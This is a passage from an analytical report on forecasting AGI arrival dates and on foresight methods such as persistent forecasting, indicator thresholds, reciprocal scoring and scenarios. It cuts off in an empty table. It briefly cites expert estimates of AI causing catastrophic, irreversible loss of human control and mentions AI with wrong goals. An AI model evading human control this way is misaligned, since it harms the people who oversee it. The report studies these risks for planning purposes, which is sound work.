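| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (2039–2065) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
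| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI | Median November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

Headlines often omit the conditions attached to some of these dates. The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. With an 80% chance of that, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and on the panel's figures it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. The AI Futures Project now assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 would fall to 42% if there were a 30% chance that governments or companies slowed development enough to prevent one by then.

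### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Differences in wording could explain the whole gap of about twenty years between the Metaculus and panel medians, since AI Impacts respondents gave dates 56 years apart for automating all tasks and automating all occupations. Forecast dates are also much earlier when AGI is defined more loosely. The October 2026 poll that Playtech reports used a much looser definition, and about two-thirds of its small sample of researchers thought AGI already existed (22%) or expected it within two years (24%) or in three to five years (19%).

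*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by RAND researchers, distinguishes three stages. A capability first exists inside the company that developed it, then people use it, and later it measurably affects the economy or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage, and economists forecast the last. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

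Definitions don't account for all of the disagreement, though, because people who answer the same question also disagree. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Forecasts also differed on a precisely defined test. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks four times out of five by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

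The choice of event matters most for a study of transformative technology, because AI might transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, they gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, for a 35% chance of a change at least as great as agriculture. Their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could change the world that much before it can do every office job.

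### Does the horizon cover the event?

The panel's medians can be turned into a yearly chance. If AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, it has a 60% chance of not arriving. With a constant yearly chance f,

(1 − f)^24 = 0.6, so f = 1 − 0.6^(1/24), or about 2.1% a year.

By the cumulative-risk formula given earlier, that comes to 10% within five years, 35% within twenty and 57% within forty.

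The calculation treats the median probability and the median year as one person's views, although they may come from different people. It also assumes a constant annual risk, which can be checked against the panel's other answers. A constant 2.1% gives 24% by 2039, 56% by 2065 and 79% by 2100, while the experts' own figures imply 20%, 60% and 80%. The assumption is therefore close, but it slightly overstates the near-term probability.

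The next table compares several forecasts in this way. Except in the rows marked as constant risk, the yearly chance can change at each date for which the forecasters gave a probability. The later columns are approximate for Metaculus and Halstead because neither gives enough information for exact figures.

| Forecast | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, AGI, constant risk | 10% | 35% | 57% |
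| Panel experts, AGI, using all their dates | 8% | 33% | 61% |
| AI Impacts survey, all tasks, constant risk | 19% | 58% | 82% |
| Metaculus, general AI | 55% | Over 75% | Over 75% |
| Halstead, Automated Coder | About 70% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Japan's next national survey is due in about five years. The slowest forecast in the table gives nearly a one in ten chance that AGI will arrive before then, while the Metaculus forecast puts the chance slightly above half. Averaging the Metaculus and panel forecasts gives a chance of about a third, setting aside the difference in definitions.

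A forty-year horizon passes the coverage test on most of these forecasts, but this offers limited reassurance. These studies differ from ordinary planning mainly in covering the period from twenty to forty years ahead. The panel's experts put between 22% and 28% of their probability in that period, and Metaculus forecasters put less than a quarter there. If general AI arrived in 2031, a study of 2055 would formally cover it, but by 2055 the world would have had the technology for 24 years. Unless the writers had allowed for that, most of what they wrote about work, war and the economy would probably be wrong.

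### Can anyone say anything reliable at that distance?

The middle half of Metaculus' forecast for general AI ends in October 2036, before the middle half of the panel's forecast for AGI begins in 2039. A well-calibrated range of this kind contains the outcome half the time. If the two groups were forecasting the same event, at most one range could contain it. A planner who wanted a date would have to choose a group before knowing which forecast was better, or decide that the definitions differed enough for both to be right.

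The forecasts also change a lot between editions of a study. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. By October it was November 2030. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An organiser who had used the Metaculus date in a thirty-year study in 2020 would have left AGI out, because 2070 was beyond the study's horizon.

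Forecasters who use all their information should not revise in a predictable direction, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they have been reacting too slowly to new information. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of expert and found that every group had moved its estimates closer in recent years. But the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved later by about eleven months, from October 2026 in an earlier copy.

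Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own and other people's forecasts of the previous 18 months. In August 2025 he had expected AI to solve 32% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 53% by the end of 2025.

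Part of his error was mathematical. On many tests, the odds of solving a problem, rather than the percentage solved, grow at a steady rate. A system that improves from 5% to 9.5% has roughly doubled its odds. Extending that 4.5-point gain in a straight line gives a score of 41% after eight such steps, but if the odds double each time, the score is 93%.

One of the misses was a thirty-year forecast. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, according to Todd, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an AI system had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the result, and doing so could take years. If the result stands, the forecast was about 28 years too late, and the error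 became apparent less than two years after the survey.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. They were also close on the share of work tasks people would do with AI's help by the end of 2025, expecting 4% when the figure was 5.7%. So forecasts of what AI can do may be less reliable than forecasts of how soon it changes the economy. But the evidence covers only a year or two, and forecasts of no change tend to be right over such short periods.

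80,000 Hours concludes that none of the forecasts is reliable enough to rule AGI in or out in the near future. They support only the weak claim that human-level AI may well arrive within forty years and might arrive within five. A study therefore has no good basis for building its account of 2055 around a particular arrival date.

### Does notice come early enough to act on?

Suppose a credible sign of a new technology appears today. The readers of a foresight exercise won't hear of it until the organisers publish their next edition, and then they need time to prepare. They will be ready only if

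warning time > wait for the next edition + response time.

This inequality does not include the length of the horizon, so looking forty years ahead instead of twenty helps only if it leads the organisers to recognise a sign earlier.

If an exercise runs every five years, a sign that appears just before publication may go unreported for almost five years. The image-recognition result of 2012, for example, just missed an edition of Global Trends. If signs appear at random points in the cycle, the chance that readers are ready in time is (W − R)/r, where W is the warning time, R the response time and r the revision interval. The chance is zero if the result is negative and 100% if the result is above one.

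| Warning time | Response time | Ready in time, study every 5 years | Ready in time, study every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 years | 20% | 100% |
| 7 years | 5 years | 40% | 100% |
| 7 years | 10 years | 0% | 0% |
| 15 years | 10 years | 100% | 100% |

People had about seven years' warning of both powered flight and nuclear weapons, counting from the result that removed the main doubt. With a response that takes five years, publishing annually turns probable failure into success, but no publishing schedule helps if the response takes ten. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the organisers recognise the sign, that it goes into the next edition, and that readers act as soon as they see it.

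Even a yearly report can be too slow to keep up with AI. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and two updates followed in October and November because the technology had moved on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that four leading companies each released a major new model between 17 November and 11 December that year. Three days before the Forecasting Research Institute closed a survey that included a question about METR's time horizon, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to what the panel expected for the end of the year.

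How much warning people will have of transformative AI depends on whether progress is gradual. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI's ability to do work tasks improves in abrupt jumps. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of how AI handled more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's list of job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Improvement was mostly continuous and spread across many kinds of task. If it continues, models will do most such tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88–97% of the time by 2030.

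An employer or a ministry could therefore follow these scores to see several years ahead which kinds of work AI is likely to take over. But the study covers only text-based tasks, and steady progress so far doesn't rule out a break in the trend, which might come if AI speeds up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to repeat its 2018–2024 progress in only two years. The median AI forecasting expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms people on month-long research projects.

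If progress triples in speed, a planner who extends the old trend and expects a capability in twelve years will see it arrive in four. A five-year response would then finish a year late even if it began immediately. The planner's best evidence of the change would be the acceleration itself, which takes time to distinguish from a run of good results.

For AI, some people think the credible sign has already appeared. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers agreed that AI would progress from helping with programming and mathematics to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about what would follow and how soon. Those at universities were more sceptical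 of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. A government could learn from these interviews what to watch for, but it would still have to judge whether the warning was credible.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that waiting for better evidence about a technology makes it harder to steer. While the technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody can say what needs changing. Once the harm is clear, firms, workers and laws depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. A city could have kept cars out of its centre quite easily in 1900, when few people foresaw the traffic. By 1960 it would have had to move homes, shops and jobs as well.

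In the inequality above, waiting for a clearer sign reduces the warning time and lengthens the response. Suppose a technology will arrive in eight years and a government could prepare in four if it started now. If the response time stayed the same, the government could wait almost four years before starting. If each year of delay adds six months to the response, it can wait only two years and eight months. After a delay of t years, 8 − t years remain and the response takes 4 + 0.5t years, so any longer delay leaves too little time.

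A long horizon is meant to make people think about a technology while they can still steer it, but they also know least about its effects when it is still thirty years away. Forecasters could tell a minister in good time to expect something important, yet be unable to say which law to change.

AI shows signs of both halves of the dilemma. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it had already reached $100 billion by July. Businesses that pay that much will resist losing the product. On the other hand, if AI assists with about 6% of work tasks, most workplaces can still change how they use it without great disruption. Steering AI may still be fairly easy but quickly becoming harder.

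### The case for a shorter horizon

Several AI experts expect the important changes within a few years. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI by 2029 or 2030, according to NDTV's *AI Surpassing Humans Debate Heats Up As Google AI Boss Tightens Timeline*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If they are right, a ministry that spends two years describing 2055 is losing time it needs to prepare for 2028.

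The AI Futures Project has a simple model that makes the case in numbers. Let u be the factor by which AI currently speeds up programmers at the leading companies, U the factor at which an Automated Coder exists, and d the time in which the gain, u − 1, doubles. The wait is

d × log2((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a final speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would be around May 2028.

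The present speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported that their speed-up had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its sample was biased towards low figures. Starting from 1.04 lengthens the wait to 44 months. If the doubling time is also ten months instead of five, the wait becomes 89 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in early 2034. Even with these pessimistic inputs, the date falls within about two editions of a five-yearly study.

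The model's inputs can be far off without changing that conclusion, which is more sensitive to the model's form. The model assumes that the gain keeps doubling until AI needs no help from programmers, but the last few tasks could prove much harder than the rest. An Automated Coder would also be a long way from AI that transforms the economy, unless it greatly accelerated research.

Fears about the near term may also depend on how people define a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi survey by researchers at MIT, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cause that much damage. This is a good reason to prepare now, but it doesn't show that planning for 2055 is impossible.

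The heads of AI companies have an interest in making their products sound imminent. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest person would probably exist within two years. In the October 2026 poll, only 6% of researchers thought that AI far beyond the best human experts already existed. But Todd scored the forecasts of company leaders in general and found them only slightly too optimistic, with things they expected in six months taking between six and eighteen. That is a reason to take their short forecasts seriously, but a much weaker reason to drop the long horizon, because the panel's figures still imply about a 40% chance that AGI won't arrive within forty years, and schools and power grids will need plans either way.

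### The case for keeping twenty to forty years

Even if AGI arrives in 2030, its largest effects may come much later. When American factories adopted electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the whole sector. A similar delay after 2030 would put the transformation between 2050 and 2070, mostly within the horizon of a study written today. A power station approved today will still be running then, as will many government institutions set up today. A country that planned only five years ahead would repeatedly start building too late.

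The slow forecasts may also be right about AGI itself. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an AI expert whom NDTV interviewed, doubts the shorter dates because current models can't reproduce some kinds of realistic human behaviour and because the supply of original training data is shrinking. AI has not yet had large effects on growth and jobs, which is consistent with a slow transformation but also with the early stages of a fast one.

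Electricity may be a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take. Factory owners had to replace engines and rearrange buildings, while software can reach millions of people at once, and capable AI might help companies adopt it. Forecasters who expected slow progress have also done worst recently; Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. Some dangers also don't depend on wide adoption. A system that can find weaknesses in computer networks is dangerous as soon as one group has it, so the relevant date for security is when the capability exists rather than when the economy changes.

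The argument from power stations and institutions is a sound case for using long-range studies to plan investment. An energy ministry should ask how much electricity computing might use in 2050, but a security ministry can't learn from the answer whether it has three or thirty years to prepare for advanced AI.

### The case for looking further ahead

A horizon of 2055, which the current British and Japanese studies share, may be too early. By the panel's figures, AGI has about a 48% chance of arriving by then, so it is slightly more likely to arrive later or not at all. If its social effects then take decades to develop, most of them would come after 2055. The AI Impacts respondents expected the chance of automating every occupation to reach 50% only in 2098.

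Some possible effects would also be permanent. Portfolio reports that researchers in the same survey gave an average chance of about 18%, and a median of 10%, that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. A study that stops at a fixed year understates what is at stake in such outcomes, because it counts only the losses up to that year, even if the damage would last for centuries.

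Extending the horizon to 2100 would raise the chance that it covers the arrival of AGI from about 60% to 80%, by the panel's estimates, but forecasters can say even less about the added years. Those years may not contain the worst danger either. Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI, with a middle range from 8 months to nearly ten years. If that is roughly right, the decisive events would follow soon after weakly general AI arrives, and a planner focused on 2090 could miss them.

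Decision-makers can also take permanent effects into account without forecasting a distant year. A government deciding whether to allow a dangerous experiment in 2027 has to consider that extinction would be irreversible, and it needs an estimate of the chance that the experiment goes wrong, which is a forecast about 2027. It doesn't need to know what the world would otherwise have been like in 2100.

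## What can be done when neither the date nor the form of a discontinuity can be forecast?

Planners who can't forecast a discontinuity can still revise their forecasts more often, decide in advance which measurements they will act on, and choose policies that work tolerably well whenever the technology arrives. There is little evidence that these practices detect a discontinuity sooner than older methods. The stronger argument for them is that an organisation loses less time or money when a surprise comes.

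### Forecasting without a publication date

The Pentagon's research office and the Defense Intelligence Agency sponsored the most ambitious design for continuous forecasting. They asked the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, how to build a system that would forecast disruptive technologies. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defined these as technologies that trigger sudden and unexpected effects. It recommended a "persistent" system, in which forecasters keep revising as new information arrives. The council's committee reasoned that a one-off study soon goes out of date because its writers can't use signs that appear after they finish.

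The sponsors had already hired the Institute for the Future in 2007 to build such a system, called X2 and later renamed Signtific. It combined expert workshops, a website where experts posted and rated signals, and online role-playing games open to anyone. According to the National Research Council, by November 2008 the Institute had invited 235 experts to the website, which held 697 signals and 262 forecasts. Too few people had rated each forecast to produce a meaningful probability, and more than half of the signals came from Americans. The committee also wanted the Institute to ask for a date with each forecast. One contributor wrote that "soft technology will be a protagonist for innovations in the twenty-first century", a claim that cannot be scored as right or wrong.

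The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) reported that Signtific's output was "of no use" for forecasting disruptive technologies. The committee had hoped to learn whether younger researchers and entrepreneurs would foresee different technologies from established experts, but the data weren't detailed enough to tell. Signtific was one early system, so its failure doesn't show that a better one couldn't work.

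The committee then outlined a replacement. Its operators would collect stories about possible futures from experts and the public, and work backwards from each story to the events that would have to happen first. They would watch for those events and revise the stories as they learned more. In one of the committee's examples, an army no longer needs petrol to move its troops. The operators might look for changes in oil prices, regulation or public attitudes, as well as new engines. The method partly deals with the problem of unknown form, because people can describe such an army without knowing what will replace petrol.

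Two features of the design address faults in RAND's 1964 survey, whose organisers dropped miniaturised electronics early on. First, the operators would keep every story. Second, when an idea seemed implausible, they would record why and what would have to change to make it plausible, then watch for that change.

The committee proposed to judge the system by its insights and the actions people took because of it, rather than by the number of correct predictions. That makes sense for a collection of unlikely events, most of which are not expected to happen, but it gives a sponsor no way to tell whether the system provides earlier warning than an ordinary panel. The committee's example is the attacks of September 2001. Intelligence analysts and the novelist Tom Clancy had both imagined airliners as weapons, but nobody was watching for signs such as students who wanted to learn to take off but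 not to land. That sign is easy to choose after the attacks, but in 2000 the system's operators would have had to watch for it alongside the signs of every other story they had kept.

Automation doesn't remove this difficulty. The committee warned that the work of comparing every item in a database with every other grows with the square of the number of items. A million items make about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in a million looked meaningful by chance, analysts would have half a million false leads to check.

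IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, later built something like the crowd forecasting part of the design. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes a programme scheduled for June 2013 to June 2015, in which about 10,000 experts would forecast about 1,000 scientific and technical events a year. IARPA describes SciCast, the resulting tournament, as the largest of its kind, with public forecasts for hundreds of events. The organisers planned to score the forecasts against outcomes, which was impossible with Signtific's vague statements. But a two-year programme can't show whether its forecasters would give early notice of a technology decades away.

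### Does frequent revision help?

Jeffrey Lerner and two colleagues (2015) at the ECRI Institute, an American non-profit that assesses medical technology, checked 20 predictions that ECRI had published between 2007 and 2010. The predictions covered four technologies, including robot-assisted cancer surgery and a new way to replace heart valves. Fifteen still held when compared with ECRI's updated forecasts from late 2013 and 2014. The errors all concerned two technologies whose prospects depended on faster-changing factors, and Lerner and his colleagues concluded that frequent revision could improve accuracy.

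Their evidence for that conclusion is weak. They looked at only four technologies, judged ECRI's early forecasts against its own later ones, and had no comparison with forecasters who revised less often. Later forecasts should also be better because they are made closer to the event, but they only help a planner if they arrive in time to change a decision. And all four technologies were already in development in 2007, so the study covers how known inventions fare, not whether forecasters notice unknown ones.

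Metaculus, whose forecasters can update at any time, analysed its own record on AI questions and found that it clearly beat simple benchmarks. It rejected a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were close to chance, citing their Brier score of 0.207. That is about a sixth better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. The result shows skill, but only on questions that have since been resolved, and it doesn't separate the benefit of revising forecasts from the benefit of combining many people's forecasts.

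A new system would also have to do better than a well-run panel that meets once. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, report one of the few checks of a panel's forecasts that also counted the technologies it missed. In 2001 the panel estimated the likelihood of breakthroughs in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease over the next twenty years. In 2017 other experts judged 15 of its 17 predictions either close to correct or right in direction. They also found three breakthroughs that the panel had not predicted.

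If all 15 successful predictions were of breakthroughs that happened, the panel anticipated 15 of 18 breakthroughs, or 83%. The share may well be lower, because a correct prediction that something was unlikely could also count as a success, and "right in direction" is a lenient standard. But there is no comparable count of misses for continuous forecasting, so nobody can say that it misses less.

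### Searching papers and patents by computer

People can read only a small part of what scientists publish, so IARPA also paid for automated scanning. IARPA (2011) announced FUSE, a programme to find emerging technologies in papers and patents from around the world. IARPA based it on the hypothesis that a new technology leaves visible traces in the public literature. That was true of penicillin, but not of British radar in 1937 or of Szilard's secret patent. FUSE also led to the software in *An indicator of technical emergence*, which calculates measures of emergence for a topic that the user supplies, so it helps someone who already suspects that the topic matters.

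In *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence, which occurs when separate fields start to rely on the same techniques. They chose this sign because transformative technologies often arise where fields overlap. With a language model, they turned statements from 278,625 research preprints and 9,793 patent applications, dated from about 2018 to 2024, into short units such as "retrieval – improves – question answering". They then grouped different names for the same thing and tracked which topics appeared together.

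Their measure of overlap is the number of papers that mention both topics divided by the number that mention at least one. If 1,000 papers mention retrieval, 500 mention chatbots and 100 mention both, the overlap is 100/1,400, or about 7%. A rise to 20% over a few years would suggest that the two fields were merging.

Several pairs of topics converged rapidly, but only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when millions of people could already see that something had changed. Some of the pairs began to separate again in 2024, so an organisation that had acted on every rise in convergence would have responded to several that were temporary. The method identified conversational agents as an emerging transformative technology as of the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

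The researchers also chose their material with hindsight. They took patent applications that mentioned large language models in the title or abstract, and tested the extraction on passages from a survey of the same subject. Someone looking for the next transformative technology in 2017 would not have known which words to search for. The term "large language model" did not appear until 2019, and a year after ChatGPT's release, major research databases still had no categories for many of the techniques behind it.

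Preprints on these topics increased at the end of 2022, about a year and a half before patent applications did in mid-2024. A company that had been watching only patents could therefore gain that much notice by also watching preprints. Sternfeld and colleagues leave to later research whether the technologies they identified will prove transformative and whether the method can predict further ahead.

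### Indicators with actions attached

An indicator is more useful if people agree beforehand how they will respond to it. They choose a measure that should change before the technology arrives, and decide who will do what when the measure passes a threshold. They can set that threshold by working backwards from how long they need to respond.

Imagine a government agency that worries about AI able to do a month of skilled programming without help, because such a system might also break into computer networks by itself. The agency needs 18 months to protect hospitals and power stations. It follows METR's time horizon, but for tasks that an AI system completes half the time instead of four times out of five. A working month is about 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every d months, the agency has to start when it reaches

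167 / 2^(18/d) hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon at which the agency must start |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 hours |
| 4 months | 7.4 hours |
| 6 months | 21 hours |

All three doubling times are realistic. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about three months since 2024 and a little over six months since 2019, and later estimates were about four months. Faster progress means the AI will look less impressive on the day the agency has to act.

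Suppose the agency had assumed a doubling time of four months and set its threshold at 7.4 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The measurement skipped the threshold because it changes only when a company releases a better model. From 12 hours, the horizon needs 3.8 more doublings to reach a working month, which would take about 15 months. An 18-month programme started at that point would finish about three months late.

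With a threshold half as high, at 3.7 hours, the agency would have started when Opus 4.5 crossed it, with about 20 months remaining on the same trend. The full agreement might require the agency to begin work on the most exposed networks at 3.7 hours, using money the legislature has already approved. To limit the cost of a false alarm, it might also require the agency to stop and review the programme if the horizon fails to double within the following year.

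In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. An agency that had assumed a six-month doubling time, with a threshold of 21 hours, might therefore have gone on waiting for a reading that METR couldn't give. Any test saturates in this way once AI systems can do nearly all of its hardest tasks.

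One remedy is to start building harder tasks well before the old ones become too easy. If new tasks take a year to build and the horizon doubles every four months, the work has to start three doublings below the ceiling, when the horizon is two hours. A simpler remedy is to agree in advance that losing a reliable measurement will trigger the action.

An agreement also has to hold when keeping it would hurt one of the parties. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, considers a leading AI company that crosses a threshold in its own safety policy without having the required protections. In theory, the company would then have to pause, but the think tank considered it very uncertain whether the company would do so or find a way to carry on.

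METR's measure showed that progress had sped up, a change that a study published every five years could easily report too late. But METR knew that AI was the technology to watch. When nobody knows what form a technology will take, planners can track effects instead, such as the cost of moving a tonne of freight or the energy that a kilogram of material can store. An invention that changes one of these should show up whatever its design. The drawback is that effects appear late. For example, a planner who tracked explosive power for a given weight would have learned of nuclear weapons only in 1945.

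### Questions linked to other questions

A conditional question asks how much a possible event would change a forecast. Let T be transformative AI by 2040, and let M be a milestone such as an AI system running a small online business at a profit for all of 2028 without help. A forecaster's answers should satisfy

P(T) = P(T if M) × P(M) + P(T if not M) × (1 − P(M)).

Suppose a forecaster gives milestone M a 30% chance, and T a 60% chance if M happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast for T is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%. If M happens, she has already said that she should move to 60%, so it will be harder for her to explain the news away. Another forecaster might also start at 32% but give 39% if M happens and 29% if it doesn't, so for him the milestone is hardly worth watching. Comparing these conditional forecasts shows the two that they disagree about how much M changes the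 chance of T, which their identical 32% forecasts would hide.

SciCast applied such links automatically. George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) gives the example of participants linking the cherry harvest to the number of honeybees. If forecasters then raised their estimate of bee deaths over the winter, the software would lower the forecast for cherries. Participants staked points to change a forecast. Larger changes required more points but earned more if they proved right, so people with good records gained influence. One well-informed dissenter could therefore move the group's forecast, whereas the same person might not change a Delphi median at all.

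Like Helmer's cross-impact tables, these links cover only events that somebody has thought of. Organisers also can't score a forecast whose condition never occurs. If M has a 30% chance of happening, there is a 70% chance that nobody will learn whether 60% was a good answer, so forecasters have less reason to think hard about it. Even if M happens, the question about 2040 stays open until 2040.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

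Reciprocal scoring lets organisers reward forecasters before the outcome is known. They put skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and score each person by how closely they predict the other group's median. If the other group's median is 20%, someone who said 12% has a squared error of (0.12 − 0.20)² = 0.0064, and someone who said 50% has an error of 0.09.

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts, can encourage honest work because both groups are trying to solve the same problem. A forecaster who cannot predict the other group's mistakes does best by working out the most reasonable answer and assuming that the other group will find it too. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) on questions with checkable answers and found it about as accurate as ordinary scoring. The organisers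 of the 2022 forecasting tournament described earlier used it for questions about the distant future.

The method is circular because it scores forecasters on whether they agree with each other, not on whether they are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that, on one of the tournament's short-range questions, superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the score AI eventually reached on the MATH test. Under this method, a participant who privately put the probability at 60% but correctly guessed that the others would be near 9.3% would have scored better by submitting 9.3%.

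| Answer given | Error under reciprocal scoring | Brier score once AI had achieved the result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 9.3% (copying the others) | 0 | 0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring would have penalised the participant for being honest, although the honest forecast was much better. The incentive works well when everyone has roughly the same information, but badly for someone like Szilard in 1934, who had every reason to expect other physicists to disagree. Organisers who want early warning should therefore publish outlying forecasts and the reasons for them, and not use reciprocal scores to decide whom to ignore.

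### Scenarios for the next few years

Governments and research institutes have begun to write AI scenarios that look about five years ahead instead of thirty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, considers several paths to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. A ministry can ask what it would regret not having started in 2026 on each path. But almost any outcome would fit within this range, so it can't count as a forecast of a discontinuity.

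The Centre for Future Generations built such scenarios by first listing 25 factors that could shape AI by influencing important decisions, then narrowing them to nine that seemed reasonably independent. One was whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, would sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. Treating each factor as something that either happens or doesn't gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures. The British government used the same general method for its AI scenarios for 2030.

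This covers far more combinations than the usual four scenarios, but the team still had to use its judgement to cut them down. For example, it ruled out an all-out AI race between the United States and China unless AI had already made research three times faster. That rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations, although governments might start racing just because they expect such a gain. The team also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought these less useful to policymakers, not because it thought them unlikely.

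The original 25 factors included a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to having superintelligent AI in less than a month. The team left it out of the nine because they judged that it would mostly raise the chance of AI with the wrong goals. The scenarios therefore don't systematically vary the factor that comes closest to a discontinuity.

The Centre says its scenarios are not predictions, but their short range is still an advantage because anyone will be able to see by 2030 which of the nine things happened. A writer who has left out something important will find out within a few years, as the *AI 2027* team did when it compared its timetable with measured progress. Finding these omissions helps with the next set of scenarios, but it doesn't show that this set gave anyone earlier warning.

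### Choosing a policy without choosing a date

Planners can also look for a policy that would do tolerably well across many possible arrival dates for the technology. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed this approach, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study. They used a computer to test policies on economic growth and pollution against a very large number of possible futures. Policies fixed in advance did badly in many of them, while a policy that set near-term targets and relaxed them if they proved too expensive did better.

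They compared policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available policy for the same future. Suppose a government is considering three ways to prepare for a dangerous technology. A full programme started now costs a lot and needs upkeep every year until the technology arrives. A staged programme begins with cheap measures and expands when an indicator passes its threshold. The third option is to wait. The table gives invented total costs, including damage, in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

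| Policy | Arrives in 2030 | Arrives in 2040 | Arrives in 2060 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
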